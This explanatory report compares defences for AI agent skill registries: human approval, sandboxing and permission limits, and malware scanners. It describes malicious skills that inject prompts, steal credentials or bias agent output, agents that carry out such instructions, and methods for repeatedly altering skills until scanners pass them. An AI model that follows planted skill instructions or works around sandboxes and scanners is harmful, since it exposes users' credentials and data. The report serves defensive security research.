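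The reviewer first asks the person who wants the skill what it is for and whether an approved tool already does the job. The reviewer then checks the publisher, looking for earlier open-source work, an organisation behind the account, and signs that the account was created for a single upload. The listing should match the repository it links to, with the same description, a licence and working installation instructions. Problems here can end the review before anyone reads the code.

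Next the reviewer chooses one commit, a saved snapshot of the repository, and reviews only that. The reviewer lists every file in it, including any that SKILL.md doesn't mention. A PDF skill might reasonably contain SKILL.md, a script to extract text and a template for the summary. If it also contains a compiled program, the reviewer asks for the source or rejects the skill.

At this point, a scanner is useful for finding passages that need attention. Echo6Bravo's checklist lets a scanner's rating raise the seriousness of a finding but never lower it, because one common tool rates a password written into code as low severity, while the Exchange rejects any submission that contains one. The checklist also covers passwords and keys in the repository's full history, since deleting one from the current version doesn't remove it from older commits.

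The reviewer has to read SKILL.md as a set of orders to the agent. For each sentence, the reviewer asks what an agent following it would do, and whether that has anything to do with summarizing a PDF. An instruction to read other folders or change the agent's settings would need a very good explanation. The reviewer then checks every command in the scripts and hooks, including those that install further packages. Those packages also need fixed versions, because otherwise the skill's behaviour can change later while its own files stay the same.

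The reviewer also records each outside address the skill contacts and what it sends there. An agent can summarize a PDF with the model it already uses, so this skill may not need to contact any. The Exchange rejects skills outright for undisclosed outside traffic, exposed credentials, weaponised behaviour or the lack of a licence.

The reviewer next checks what access the skill requests. The skill needs to read the report and write a summary somewhere, but it doesn't need saved passwords, the user's email or every file in the home directory. A reviewer who finds requests for these should refuse the skill or approve it only with narrower permissions.

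Finally, the reviewer installs the chosen commit in an isolated environment, following only the publisher's instructions, and runs it on a sample report. Any file access or connection the documentation doesn't mention becomes a finding. If the skill is approved, the record should include the commit, the reviewer's name, and any findings accepted and why, so whoever handles the next update can start from there. For a skill of this size, all of this might take an hour or two.

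### What government agencies recommend

Official advice supports approval by the organisation but is less specific about how to carry it out. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Cyber Security Centre, 2026) is joint guidance for organisations that design, deploy or operate AI agents. Six cyber agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States issued it on 1 May 2026, according to the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, 2026).

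*Interagency AI agent guidance risks and best practices*, a summary by the law firm Reed Smith, tells organisations to keep a registry of trusted third-party components and use only those on their approved list. The trade publication TechInformed adds that the agencies behind the guidance want readable logs of tool use and an inventory of the software components in each agent's workflow, which brings agents into ordinary procurement and supply-chain review.

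An approved list takes the decision away from the employee who wants a tool and from the agent that might install it. Reed Smith also includes a ban on agents changing their own privileges, which an agent would come close to doing if it could add skills to its own list.

The same month, the US National Security Agency published separate advice on MCP servers, *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026). TechInformed's *NSA warns enterprises over security gaps in AI agent protocol* reports that poor approval workflows are among the weaknesses the advice covers. The protocol can't enforce consent, according to its own specification, so approval depends on the software that connects to a server and on whoever configures it.

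This guidance doesn't settle whether scanners can replace human review, because an organisation could follow it by putting everything a scanner passed on its approved list. It also offers little to someone running OpenClaw at home, who has no security team and would be approving their own requests.

### Cost and delay

The main objection to human approval is that it is slow and expensive. Even ten minutes per skill adds up to years of work on a registry the size of ClawHub, and a review like the one above takes far longer. Few people know how to review skills well. If approval takes too long, people waiting for a tool may install it without asking.

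Nobody needs to approve a whole registry. The directory page *trailofbits/skills-curated* listed 29 plugins in Trail of Bits' collection in November 2026, one more than in March. ClawHub had more than 2,000 times as many skills in May. At two hours per plugin, one reviewer could read the whole Trail of Bits collection in about a week and a half. SourcePulse's *skills-curated* recorded 18 pull requests in one 30-day period during the collection's first months. Reviewing those at the same pace would take about a week, though some were probably small changes that needed less time.

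Human approval can replace a scanner for a company whose staff need a few dozen tools. It can't do the same for a large public registry that stays open to everyone, because much of the registry's value lies in obscure skills that only a few people want, and curators are unlikely to review them.

Organisations can share some of the reviewing. Anyone can install from Trail of Bits' collection, so a small firm without security staff can benefit from reviews that specialists have already done. Trail of Bits can establish what a script does, but it can't know whether another firm needs the script or whether it is suitable for that firm's data.

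Reviewing updates is likely to take more work than the first review. If a list has 50 plugins and each changes once a month, reviewers have 600 updates a year to check, although they can often read only what changed. Pinning makes the delay easier to bear, because staff can keep using the old version while they wait. But when an update fixes a security flaw, staff keep running the flawed version until reviewers approve the fix.

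## The case for restricting what a dependency can do

The third position is that some malicious dependencies will pass any check, so security should come mainly from limits on what a running dependency can reach. These limits apply while the dependency runs, so unlike a scan or a review, they also cover an update that nobody has read.

### CertiK's argument

The security company CertiK compares OpenClaw to an operating system and skills to its apps in *Skill Scanning Is Not a Security Boundary* (March 2026). Apple reviews apps before listing them, but it also makes them run in a sandbox and ask for permissions, so a bad app that gets through review can do only limited damage. CertiK found OpenClaw's equivalent controls too optional and too coarse to limit damage this way, which left scans and warnings as the main protection.

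CertiK tested OpenClaw's screening with a skill containing a security flaw that an outsider could exploit. OpenClaw's own review marked the skill suspicious, but VirusTotal had not finished its analysis, and the skill installed without a meaningful warning. CertiK then used the flaw to run a command on the host machine. ClawHub has since changed its pipeline, which may have closed that gap. But honest developers also write such flaws by accident, and a scanner that looks for bad intent may miss them. A sandbox limits the damage whether the flaw is deliberate or accidental.

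CertiK markets its own skill scanner, but it also wants agent software to run third-party skills in a sandbox by default and limit each skill to the access it declares. Until then, it considers OpenClaw secure only in lower-value environments, away from sensitive files and credentials.

*Beyond Maliciousness* (Pandey, Singh and colleagues, 2026) supports CertiK's concern. The researchers profiled what 6,309 skills from ClawHub and SkillsMP could do, whatever their intent. They rated 1,621 as high or critical risk because of the access involved, and their own scan judged 1,306 of those benign. Most of those verdicts are probably right, since the researchers read 140 randomly chosen benign skills in full and found no missed attacks. A scanner that caught every malicious skill would therefore still admit many that could do serious damage through a flaw or a mistake by the agent.

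### Five limits and what they stop

The broadest limit isolates a dependency's commands from the rest of the machine. Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool* describes an optional Claude Code sandbox in which commands can write only to the folder the user is working in. The operating system enforces this on each command and every program it starts, so the limit holds even if the model has followed a hostile instruction. OpenClaw's *Sandboxing* explains that OpenClaw can run an agent's tools in a container, an isolated environment that by default has its own workspace instead of the user's. Either arrangement stops a skill's commands from changing the user's login scripts or system programs. Claude Code can also run sandboxed commands without asking for approval each time, which can save people work.

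Declared permissions narrow each skill's access further. The Agent Skills format has a field that looks like a permission list, but in at least one major agent it only removes confirmation prompts for the tools it names. The agent can still use every other tool. Pandey and colleagues found that 770 of 6,061 skills with readable headers declared anything in that field, and 457 of those understated what their files could do.

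Pan, Sun and colleagues (2026) built *SkillGuard*, a system that enforces permissions. Each skill comes with a manifest, a file listing the capabilities the skill needs. Before each tool call, SkillGuard works out which capability the call uses and checks it against the manifest. One shell command can do many things, so a language model also reads the command and any scripts it runs to infer what they need. In one test, a skill for editing Word documents contained an added script that sent the document to an outside server. The manifest didn't list sending data to the web, so SkillGuard blocked the script.

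Many attacks still succeeded with SkillGuard. In 150 runs across three agents, attacks that blended into a skill's ordinary instructions worked 31 times, down from 53 without it. More obvious attacks worked 27 times, down from 55. The test favored SkillGuard because the researchers wrote the manifests themselves from clean copies of the skills, while in a registry the attacker would write the manifest too. They also approved every permission a manifest declared, so a careful user might have stopped a few more attacks. With the blended attacks present, agents completed the user's own task less often, in 100 of 124 runs, down from 108. The entire drop came from OpenAI's Codex CLI.

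The third limit is to remove standing secrets, meaning passwords and access keys that stay where any program the user runs can find them. They are often in environment variables, which are named values that a program inherits from the one that started it. Claude Code's sandboxed commands inherit these variables by default, including any credentials in them, though a setting removes Anthropic and cloud provider credentials. The default limits also let commands read password files in the user's home folder. OpenClaw's containers don't inherit the host's environment variables, so the user has to pass in any key a skill needs. But OpenClaw uses one container per agent by default, so a key supplied for one skill may be available to the agent's other skills.

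An approved list of network addresses stops a skill from sending out what it has read or downloading more code. Claude Code's sandbox starts with an empty list and asks the user the first time a command needs a new address. OpenClaw's containers have no network access unless the user grants it. Anthropic warns that allowing a broad address such as github.com can let data leak out. Claude Code's filter also relies on the requested address and doesn't inspect encrypted traffic, so an organisation that needs a stronger guarantee has to supply its own proxy.

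Finally, the agent software can make a skill's files read-only while the agent uses them. OpenClaw copies skills into its sandbox as read-only files, and Docker, which makes container software, can attach a shared skill folder that agents can read but not modify. This keeps a skill from rewriting its own instructions, or another skill's, partway through use. It has no effect on new versions from the publisher, which arrive from outside the sandbox.

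### A formatting skill that looks for a password

Suppose a scanner has passed a skill that applies a company's house style to Word documents. Its script does the formatting, but with full access it also opens the file in the user's home folder that holds their cloud password and sends the contents to an outside server. The user gets a formatted document and has no reason to suspect anything.

The user then turns on isolation with Claude Code's default file limits. The script can no longer change anything outside the project folder, but it can still read the password, so the user has to block the home folder too. A rule that also covers the agent's own file tools is best, because those tools run outside the sandbox and SKILL.md could tell the agent to open the password file. That file is now blocked, but an environment variable contains another copy of the password.

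The manifest declares permission only to read and write documents, so the system refuses the script access to a secret, provided it recognises what the script is doing. If the publisher had listed secrets in the manifest, whoever approves it would see a formatting tool that requests a cloud password, which is much easier to notice than a line in a script.

Clearing secrets from the environment removes the second copy of the password, so the script finds nothing there even if the permission check fails. But someone may have saved the same password in a notes file in the project folder, which the skill can read. A list of approved network addresses prevents the script from sending that copy out. A formatter doesn't need the network, so its list stays empty unless the user approves an address. Making the skill's files read-only also stops the script from rewriting SKILL.md to try again in a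 later session, when the user may have loosened the limits.

Anthropic advises limiting both file and network access. Without network limits, a compromised agent can send out sensitive files, and without file limits, it can tamper with the system to gain network access.

### What the limits can't secure

The formatting skill is easy to confine because it has no legitimate use for passwords or the network. Confinement does much less against a skill that misuses access it needs. *RuntimeTickets* (Gao, Liu and He, 2026) describes a skill that drafts a report and emails it to a named recipient. A malicious version also emails the user's credentials to that recipient, and a list of approved addresses allows both messages.

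The researchers tested this with malicious skills from published datasets, on OpenClaw and another agent framework, Hermes. A fixed list of approved addresses let through 75 per cent of the attacks the agents attempted. Such lists would probably do better in ordinary use, because the researchers had deliberately approved the destinations that the attacks named most often. The test represents an attacker who can read data sent to a service the user already relies on. In a supplementary test on Claude Code, SkillGuard let through every attempted attack, because it judged commands by the capability they used and not by where they sent data.

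RuntimeTickets replaces the fixed list with limits for each task. A language model proposes them before the run, and ordinary software rejects any proposal that goes beyond the access already granted. During the run, the software forwards a message e only if it meets three conditions:

r(e) = s, c(x(e)) is true, and n(ρ) + n(e) ≤ L.

The message's recipient, r(e), must be the task's recipient, s. The message's contents, x(e), must pass a check, c, that they are what the task should deliver. The amount already sent, n(ρ), plus the amount in this message, n(e), must not exceed the task's limit, L.

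This stopped every attack and blocked no harmless run, but the test conditions made that easier. The researchers specified in advance what each task should deliver. The legitimate deliveries were also unencrypted while the attacks used encryption, so the software could hold back messages it couldn't read. Much legitimate traffic is encrypted too, so a real deployment would need some way to inspect it. *SkillScope* (2026) takes a similar approach, judging each action by whether the user's current task permits and requires it.

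Confinement also doesn't check whether the result is correct. The formatting skill could change a sales figure while adjusting the headings, using only the file access it needs. Hostile instructions can bias what an agent writes without making it access a forbidden file or address. According to *SoK* (2026), the only sandbox for written instructions is the model's own handling of them, and prompt injection can bypass it.

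The limits also fail if people switch them off. CertiK expects users to choose to run without a sandbox when it breaks common skills or asks for confirmation too often. In Claude Code, if the sandbox makes a command fail, the model may propose rerunning it outside the sandbox, and the user only has to approve. If the sandbox can't start, Claude Code by default shows a warning and runs commands without it. Administrators can disable these reruns and make Claude Code exit if the sandbox can't start, but developers can still add to the list of commands that run outside it.

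### The reply from the other two positions

Supporters of scanning and of human approval can both answer that many agents run without these limits today. OpenClaw leaves sandboxing off by default. Isolation in Claude Code is also optional, as *Towards Secure Agent Skills* notes, and doesn't work on Windows without a Linux layer. CertiK's *OpenClaw Security Report* counts more than 135,000 OpenClaw installations exposed to the internet and lists disabled sandboxes among the common mistakes, though its summary doesn't give the number that ran without one. Zhuang, Xing and colleagues (2026) point out in *AgentTrap* that file policy, network access and stored credentials can decide whether a malicious skill does any harm. People who haven't set any limits depend on a scanner's verdict or their own judgement.

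Turning on a sandbox doesn't confine everything either. OpenClaw's plugins run inside its Gateway, a central process that stays outside the sandbox, so the decision to install a plugin is still the main protection. OpenClaw tells users to treat plugins as trusted code. Claude Code's sandbox doesn't cover everything that runs in a session, according to Anthropic's *Sandbox environments*, which describes containers and virtual machines as outer boundaries. CertiK also lists past flaws in which new sessions started from a restricted OpenClaw session didn't keep its restrictions.

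The other objection is that someone must still decide which permissions to grant. In the sample by Pandey and colleagues, half the skills showed signs that they could run shell commands, 31 per cent that they could send data over the network, and 13 per cent that they could access credentials. A skill that can run shell commands can do most other things too, unless the operating system also limits its access to files and the network. Whoever sets the permissions can make errors much like a scanner's, letting attacks through by granting too much or breaking useful skills by granting too little.

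Software can help people decide what access to allow a skill by listing the access it appears to use, although a trial run may miss access that the skill uses only occasionally. The hardest cases are skills that can't work without a credential, because someone has to decide whether to trust them with one.

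## What scanners miss when attackers prepare for them

Published miss rates for skill scanners range from under 2 per cent to more than 90 per cent. Part of the spread comes from the scanners, because some use only fixed rules and others add a language model. Most of the rest comes from how the attacker prepares. The better scanners catch most attacks that weren't written with a particular scanner in mind, but they do much worse when the attacker runs the skill through the scanner first and keeps changing it until it passes.

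### Attacks written without a scanner in mind

Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026) began *MalSkillBench* with 703 malicious skills from ClawHub, which they found through public reports of attacks. The collection was too uniform to be a fair test. Two accounts had published 81 per cent of the skills, and 86 per cent used a fake prerequisite, as in ClawHavoc, so a scanner that recognised only that pattern would score well.

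The researchers therefore generated 3,214 more malicious skills. They sorted attacks by where the harmful step is (in code, written instructions or both), the harm it does and its position in the skill, which gave 108 combinations. A language model wrote skills for each combination, based on known malicious software packages and published prompt injections. A coding agent then ran each skill in an isolated environment, and the researchers kept only those whose harmful behaviour appeared in the system's records or was confirmed by a second model. They added 27 samples from the scanners' own test suites. For comparison, they treated 4,000 of ClawHub's most downloaded skills as harmless.

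They ran twelve scanner configurations on the whole set. The best was Sentry Skill Scanner, from the software company Sentry, in the mode that uses a language model. These are the detection rates for four of the twelve:

| Scanner | All attacks | Code injection | Prompt injection | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentry, with a model | 98.4% | 99.8% | 97.6% | 99.8% |
| Cisco, with a model | 92.7% | 96.5% | 83.1% | 98.9% |
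| A.I.G (Tencent) | 86.6% | 99.2% | 74.8% | 99.1% |
| Cisco, rules only | 35.6% | 46.9% | 18.7% | 72.0% |

Sentry's scanner missed only 64 of the 3,944 malicious skills, though it also flagged 937 of the 4,000 harmless ones. It found nearly all the prompt injections, although the paper's abstract gives 98.4 per cent as the best scanner's result on code injection and describes a collapse on prompt injection. Only the other three scanners dropped sharply. The drop was worst for attacks that slip false or biased content into what the agent writes, where A.I.G caught 35.8 per cent and Cisco's scanner with a model caught 32.1 per cent. Guo and colleagues explain that written instructions often lack the definite signs, such as a download, that code usually leaves.

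VirusTotal's results depended almost entirely on which attacks were in the test. It found 21.6 per cent of the full set but 87.9 per cent of the 703 real skills, because it recognises the malware that those skills install. Among the real skills, it caught 99.3 per cent of those that delivered malware and 9.1 per cent of those that stole credentials directly. A registry that judged scanners only by past attacks would rank it near the top, but an attacker could evade it with a different kind of attack. The collection of real skills also can't include any attack that nobody has noticed yet.

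Some features of the benchmark make scanners look better than they would in use. Guo and colleagues didn't alter any skill to get past a scanner. They also kept prompt injections that the test agent had recognised and refused, which scanners may also find easier to recognise. However, they ran the model-based scanners on small models, GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, and larger ones might have done better.

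In AgentTrap, Zhuang and colleagues found much lower detection rates. They took ten malicious or unsafe skills from ClawHub and made 81 more by adding attacks to popular harmless skills, then gave each scanner the complete packages. The best outside scanner, which combines text rules with a language model, flagged 50 of the 91. Cisco's scanner without a model flagged 26, and VirusTotal flagged none. For safety, the researchers pointed the attacks at inert addresses, so antivirus engines probably had no known malware or malicious server to recognise. They also spread the attacks evenly over 16 kinds of harm, so the results don't estimate what a scanner would miss on a real registry.

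Their own model-based check did far better, flagging 80 of the 91 and only two of 50 harmless packages. It ran on GPT-5.4-mini, the same small model that Guo and colleagues used for two of their scanners. The same team designed the attacks and wrote the check's instructions, so 80 is probably optimistic. Still, the result suggests that better instructions can greatly improve a scanner without changing its model.

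A missed attack doesn't always succeed, because the agent may refuse to carry it out. Claude Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code blocked or refused 56 of the 91 attacks, and 33 succeeded. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, with basic tools and no agent framework, refused five and carried out 75. A registry serves users of many agents, so it can't count on the agent to catch what its scanner missed.

Yang, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs*, tested six detectors on skills from seven collections and read the failures. The best overall was skill-vetter, a skill that guides a coding agent through a review. With the Qwen3.6 model, it missed 7.0 per cent of the malicious skills and flagged 6.3 per cent of the harmless ones. The best detector used by a public registry was Cisco's, which, also with Qwen3.6, missed 4.9 per cent of the malicious skills and flagged 17.8 per cent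 of the harmless ones.

Scanners missed some attacks because no rule covered them. In other cases, the detector found the malicious behaviour but rated it too low to block the skill, or a language model reviewed a correct finding and dismissed it. Better instructions can reduce those last failures, which are errors of judgement. When Yang and colleagues rewrote skill-vetter's prompts, its average score improved in eight of nine test settings. However, they didn't then adapt the malicious skills to the new prompts, as an attacker would.

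### Attacks adjusted until they pass

Trail of Bits made four malicious skills to try to evade scanners, and found a way past every scanner it tested: both of ClawHub's checks, Cisco's scanner, and the scanners from Gen, Socket and Snyk that skills.sh runs. Three of the skills together took less than an hour to devise and build. The fourth took a few hours because it relied on an innocent-sounding explanation, and the researchers had to try several wordings.

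Some of the scanners didn't read everything in the package that an agent could use, while others read the dangerous part and misjudged it. Cisco's scanner, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, raised three low-severity findings about the fourth skill and still called it safe. Yang and colleagues found the same kind of failure in skills that nobody had adjusted to evade scanners.

Trail of Bits tested only four skills, too few to estimate a detection rate. It also did not compare them with harmless skills, and its staff are security specialists. The exercise does show that getting past scanning took one person at most a day's work. It took so little because a scanner's makers have to commit to a design before the attacker does anything. The attacker can then run an open-source scanner privately as often as necessary, learn from each result and publish only the version that passes, without anyone at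 the registry seeing the failed attempts.

A simple calculation gives an idea of what this does to a good detection rate. If a scanner catches each new version of an attack with probability d, and each result is independent of the others, the chance that at least one of n versions gets through is

1 − dⁿ.

At the 98.4 per cent detection rate that Sentry's scanner achieved, an attacker who submits 43 versions has an even chance of getting one past it, and one who submits 100 has an 80 per cent chance. These figures are for independent attempts. In practice, a rule that catches one version will often catch the next for the same reason, so the attacker may need more tries. An attacker who can see which rule fired may need far fewer.

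Ji, Xu and colleagues (2026) at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology automated this process in *Cloak and Detonate*. They altered 1,613 malicious skills from an archive of ClawHub in two ways while keeping the original attack. One method changed how the harmful part looked, and the other moved it out of the scanner's view. For the first method, the software rescanned the skill after every change and kept only changes that reduced the number of findings.

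The second method got more than 90 per cent of the skills past each of eight scanners, and more than 99.8 per cent past five. The first method got 68 per cent past one rule-based scanner, more than 80 per cent past five others and 96 per cent past Cisco's. To check that the alterations don't break skills, the researchers also altered the ordinary skills in a set of 87 tasks. Codex and Claude Code completed the tasks about as often as with the originals.

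These percentages are for a strong attacker under favourable conditions. Ji and colleagues assumed the attacker could read the scanners' rules and prompts, which was realistic for these eight because all are open source. They did not test the closed services on skills.sh. To save money, they ran the two model-based scanners, Cisco's and one called Nova, on a random sample of 100 skills. Cisco's scanner produced only 44 serious findings on its sample before the first alteration and 26 before the second, so its rates are based on a few dozen skills at most.

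The rates also count only skills that a scanner had flagged before the alteration, so they leave out skills the scanner missed from the start, which would also get through. The malicious labels came from published lists of known attacks, which Ji and colleagues describe as noisy and partly circular.

Ji and colleagues later tested the 622 of Guo and colleagues' 703 real skills whose attacks they could reproduce in a sandbox. Cisco's scanner, run without a model, flagged 98.6 per cent of the originals, but only 10.1 per cent after alteration by one method and 9.6 per cent by the other. Guo and colleagues had found that the same scanner, also without a model, caught less than a quarter of the 703. This gap makes the 98.6 per cent starting point doubtful, though the two teams may have used different settings or different thresholds for a detection. The size of the drop is harder to dismiss,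 because Ji and colleagues measured detection the same way before and after alteration.

Cisco's scanner did better in an independent test. *SkillSentry* (2026), which introduces a detector unrelated to Sentry's, tests scanners on a set that includes skills altered by both HKUST methods, apparently about fifty of each. Cisco's scanner with a model caught 75.6 per cent of the skills altered by the first method and 98 per cent of those altered by the second, with false alarms on about a fifth of the harmless skills. The other six configurations of existing scanners caught between none and 49 per cent. The researchers were promoting a competing detector, so they had no obvious reason to favour Cisco. The difference from HKUST's result may be due to the model the scanner used, or the skills may not have been tuned against that exact configuration.

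How well a disguise works seems to depend on the scanner it is used against. Ji and colleagues also applied an earlier published alteration method to their skills, and it did not reduce the findings of any of the eight scanners. In the *SkillSentry* test, a similar method hid every skill from four of the seven scanner configurations.

It isn't clear how many real attackers take this much trouble. ClawHavoc's attackers mostly reused one idea under many names, and the 703 skills in Guo and colleagues' collection suggest that such crude campaigns account for most known attacks. Scanners are useful against these campaigns. But known attacks are the ones that were discovered, so they are a poor guide to what careful attackers do. Unit 42 found five malicious skills that ClawHub's screening hadn't blocked.

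### What undecidability rules out

Ji and colleagues also argue that no program can detect malware perfectly, a theoretical limit they trace to Fred Cohen's 1987 paper on computer viruses. In computer science terms, the problem is undecidable.

Suppose a perfect scanner D exists, one that always finishes and always gives the right verdict, "malicious" or "harmless", on any program. Someone could then write a program P that contains a copy of D, runs it on P itself, and acts on the answer in this way:

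P does harm if and only if D(P) = harmless.

Suppose an extension runs the scanner on itself, then does harm if the scanner calls it harmless and nothing if the scanner calls it malicious. The scanner is wrong in both cases, so a perfect scanner can't exist.

The proof needs only one program that the scanner misjudges, so it doesn't limit how many real attacks a scanner can catch. A scanner could miss one malicious skill in a million, or none if it can raise false alarms, without contradicting the proof. Rejecting every skill would catch every attack. Rejecting every skill that the scanner can't fully analyse would be more useful, but how useful depends on how many harmless skills it would block.

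A registry can also avoid the proof's limit by restricting what skills may contain. If scripts could use only a short list of simple commands, a scanner could in principle work out everything they might do. This wouldn't work for SKILL.md, because a model may respond to the same file differently from one run to the next.

The theorem is a poor argument for human review, because people face the same problem. An attacker who can predict a reviewer's verdict can build the same trap around the reviewer. Even without a trap, nobody can always tell from reading a long program whether it will ever reach a particular line. A sandbox trial doesn't get around the limit either, since Ji and colleagues acknowledge that no trial is guaranteed to trigger behaviour that an attacker has made conditional. If undecidability favours any of the three positions, it favours confinement, which limits damage without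 needing a correct verdict.

### What defenders can change

Most of the gaps in these tests are ordinary engineering problems that scanner makers can address in several ways. The simplest is to reject any package that a scanner can't read in full. ClawHub accepts only approved file types, and Trail of Bits found that this considerably narrowed its options for attack without really limiting what legitimate skills can do. Trail of Bits also contributed a similar strict mode to Cisco's scanner and extended the scanner's checks to JavaScript and TypeScript, two common programming languages that its more thorough analysis had not covered.

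Trail of Bits got a skill past ClawHub using only permitted files. Strict mode also does not stop the skill that relied on an innocent explanation, because that skill follows the format.

Vendors can also fix a gap once somebody reports it. Truong-Le and colleagues describe a version of Cisco's scanner that inspects a file type the scanner skipped when Trail of Bits tested it. ClawHub has changed its pipeline too, and nobody has published a comparable attack on the new one. But attackers have good reason not to report the gaps they find, and even a prompt fix doesn't protect people who have already installed a malicious skill that got through.

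Keeping the rules private would make HKUST's method harder to use, because its software needs to know what triggers each rule. The three scanners on skills.sh are already closed services, which is why Yang and colleagues left them out of their study, but Trail of Bits still got past all three. An attacker who can see the verdict can manage without the rules by uploading a skill, reading the report and trying again. A registry could slow this down by limiting uploads from new accounts or delaying its reports, though this would also inconvenience honest authors.

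Secrecy also gives little protection unless it is complete. ClawHub's rule-based engine runs only as a service, but its source code is public. Yang and colleagues rebuilt the engine from that code and reproduced ClawHub's published results on all six skills they checked. An attacker could do the same. When the rules are fully secret, outside researchers can't find out why a scanner fails, and buyers have to rely on the vendor's account of how good it is.

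Changing the rules often is probably better than hiding them. An attacker who has tuned a skill to pass one version of the rules can't be sure it will pass the next, particularly if the registry rescans old listings or varies the model it uses. This removes some of the advantage of attacking second, because the defender can still respond after the skill is public. But rescanning doesn't protect people who install a malicious skill before a later scan catches it.

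Stronger models are the most promising response, at least against written instructions. In MalSkillBench, every model-based scanner in the table above did far better on prompt injection than Cisco's rules alone. The choice of model can also make a large difference. On one collection of real malicious skills, Yang and colleagues scored A.I.G at 0.16 with DeepSeek-V4 and 0.79 with Qwen3.6, on a scale from 0 to 1 that combines detection rate and precision. Registries can afford better models than most of these studies used, since even a few cents per skill is far less than a human review costs.

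Trail of Bits' fourth skill is the main evidence that a stronger model won't be enough. Sonnet 4.6, a relatively capable model for scanning work, read the harmful instruction, described part of the risk correctly, and accepted the skill's explanation for it. A better model might be harder to persuade, but a false innocent explanation can look exactly like a true one when the package doesn't contain the facts needed to check it, such as who owns a server. A scanner could look up some of those facts, as Tenable's does for publishers. Attackers can also use the stronger model to draft new versions and test them before publishing. None of these studies measured whether attackers or scanners gain more when both have the stronger model.

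## How often scanners raise false alarms

A registry could catch more attacks by making its scanner stricter, but a stricter scanner also flags more harmless skills. NVIDIA's SkillSpector already flags far too many to decide on its own which skills a registry should accept. Yang and colleagues collected its reports on 84,560 ClawHub skills and found that it advised against installing 45.8 per cent of them. Only about 1 per cent of ClawHub's skills were malicious in the April count, so almost all of those warnings concerned non-malicious skills. NVIDIA doesn't intend the warnings to block skills. *ClawHub Security Signals*, which NVIDIA staff co-wrote, describes them as advice about a skill's risks.

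### What people do with a noisy gate

When a scanner keeps blocking people's tools by mistake, they look for ways around it. *ClawHub Security Signals* cites research in which software engineers routinely ignored or suppressed warnings from analysis tools. *After the Party* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) cites an earlier study in which malware detectors did not meet package-repository administrators' demand for almost no false alarms. In one month, OpenClaw closed more than 700 moderation issues on ClawHub, and about 460 of them were appeals from authors whose skills the automated "suspicious" flag had marked by mistake. That count excludes authors who did not appeal.

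False alarms do more harm when employees can quickly override warnings. An employee who has clicked through twenty false warnings in a row probably won't read the next one closely, and a warning about a malicious skill looks the same as the others.

The operator can instead make the gate less sensitive, which lets more attacks through. *MaliciousSkillBench* (2026) compared three scanners and a simple word-frequency classifier on skills from sources the classifier had not been trained on. Cisco's scanner, running without a language model, flagged only 1.1 per cent of the harmless skills and 2.5 per cent of the malicious ones. SkillSpector's rules flagged 0.6 per cent of the harmless skills and none of the malicious ones. The third scanner, SkillFortify, did badly on both measures. The word-frequency classifier flagged 95.6 per cent of the malicious skills, but also 62.4 per cent of the harmless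 ones.

### Five systems on the same 140 skills

Truong-Le and colleagues tried to get past this trade-off by adding evidence from a sandbox trial. They collected 700 skills, 400 malicious and 300 harmless, and set aside 140 for the final test. With the other 560 they developed their own system and chose how many alerts from each rule-based scanner should count as a flag. These are the results on the 140:

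| System | Malicious skills caught (of 80) | Harmless skills flagged (of 60) |
|---|---|---|
| OSS-Detect-Backdoor, Microsoft's rules for software packages | 26 | 17 |
| Public YARA rules | 73 | 49 |
| Cisco's scanner, default settings | 73 | 33 |
| Cisco's scanner with a language model | 68 | 40 |
| Truong-Le and colleagues' combined system | 68 | 5 |

With Cisco's default settings, the best cut-off was a single alert, apparently of any severity. Cisco's own rule blocks a skill only when a finding is high or critical, so a company using the tool as shipped would probably see fewer false alarms than 33 in 60 but miss more attacks.

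Counting alerts was a poor way to find malicious skills. The YARA rules fired an average of 106 times per harmless skill and 60 times per malicious one, perhaps because harmless skills tend to be longer and contain more ordinary code.

Adding a language model made Cisco's scanner worse on both measures. The model was small, Qwen3 with 8 billion parameters, and a larger one might have done better. According to Yang and colleagues, Cisco's design lets the model add findings or raise their severity, but not remove a finding that came from a rule. A separate, optional filtering model removes those.

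The combined system first uses rules to mark suspicious passages in the skill's files. Then Claude Opus 4.8 uses the skill for up to five minutes in an isolated container, under instructions to skip anything dangerous and record what it skipped. The container logs the programs that run, the files that change and the network traffic. Finally, a group of model agents led by a much larger Qwen model weighs the rule findings, the sandbox record and published reports of known attacks, and gives a verdict.

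Truong-Le and colleagues also ran an ablation, a test that removes parts of a system to find out which ones matter. They gave the same group of agents different evidence about the same 140 skills:

| Evidence | Malicious skills caught (of 80) | Harmless skills flagged (of 60) |
|---|---|---|
| The skill's contents only | 54 | 21 |
| Contents and rule findings | 28 | 3 |
| Contents and sandbox record | 63 | 5 |
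| All three | 68 | 5 |

Most of the improvement came from the sandbox record, which cut false alarms from 21 to 5 and helped the agents find nine more malicious skills. Rule findings alone cut false alarms to 3 but also halved the number of attacks caught. The agents may have taken a short list of findings as reassurance, though the paper doesn't test that.

These results come from one sandbox run per skill, and none of the malicious skills was designed to evade this system. The comparison with Cisco's scanner isn't a fair test of design, because the combined system used far stronger models. The false alarm rate was 8 per cent (five out of 60), but a sample that small is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 4 to 18 per cent.

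### Harmless skills that nobody checked

A false alarm rate is reliable only if there is good evidence that the harmless skills are harmless. Truong-Le and colleagues didn't check 200 of their 300 harmless skills, which came from a public list called Awesome Agent Skills. They call these skills "source-benign", meaning only that the source is reputable. If some are malicious, a few of the false alarms were correct. Such errors can't explain much of the 55 per cent false alarm rate for Cisco's default settings, since more than half of a curated list would have to be malicious.

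A more serious difficulty is that a skill can be unsafe without being malicious. *SkillSecurer* (2026) ran its own detector on 130 skills that its researchers considered likely to be harmless. A majority of human reviewers confirmed 74 of the detector's 87 findings as real weaknesses, though not as deliberate attacks. Whether those 74 count as false alarms depends on the purpose of the scan. A company that wants to keep out badly built tools would find them useful, but a public registry that blocked every skill with a weakness would lose many honest developers.

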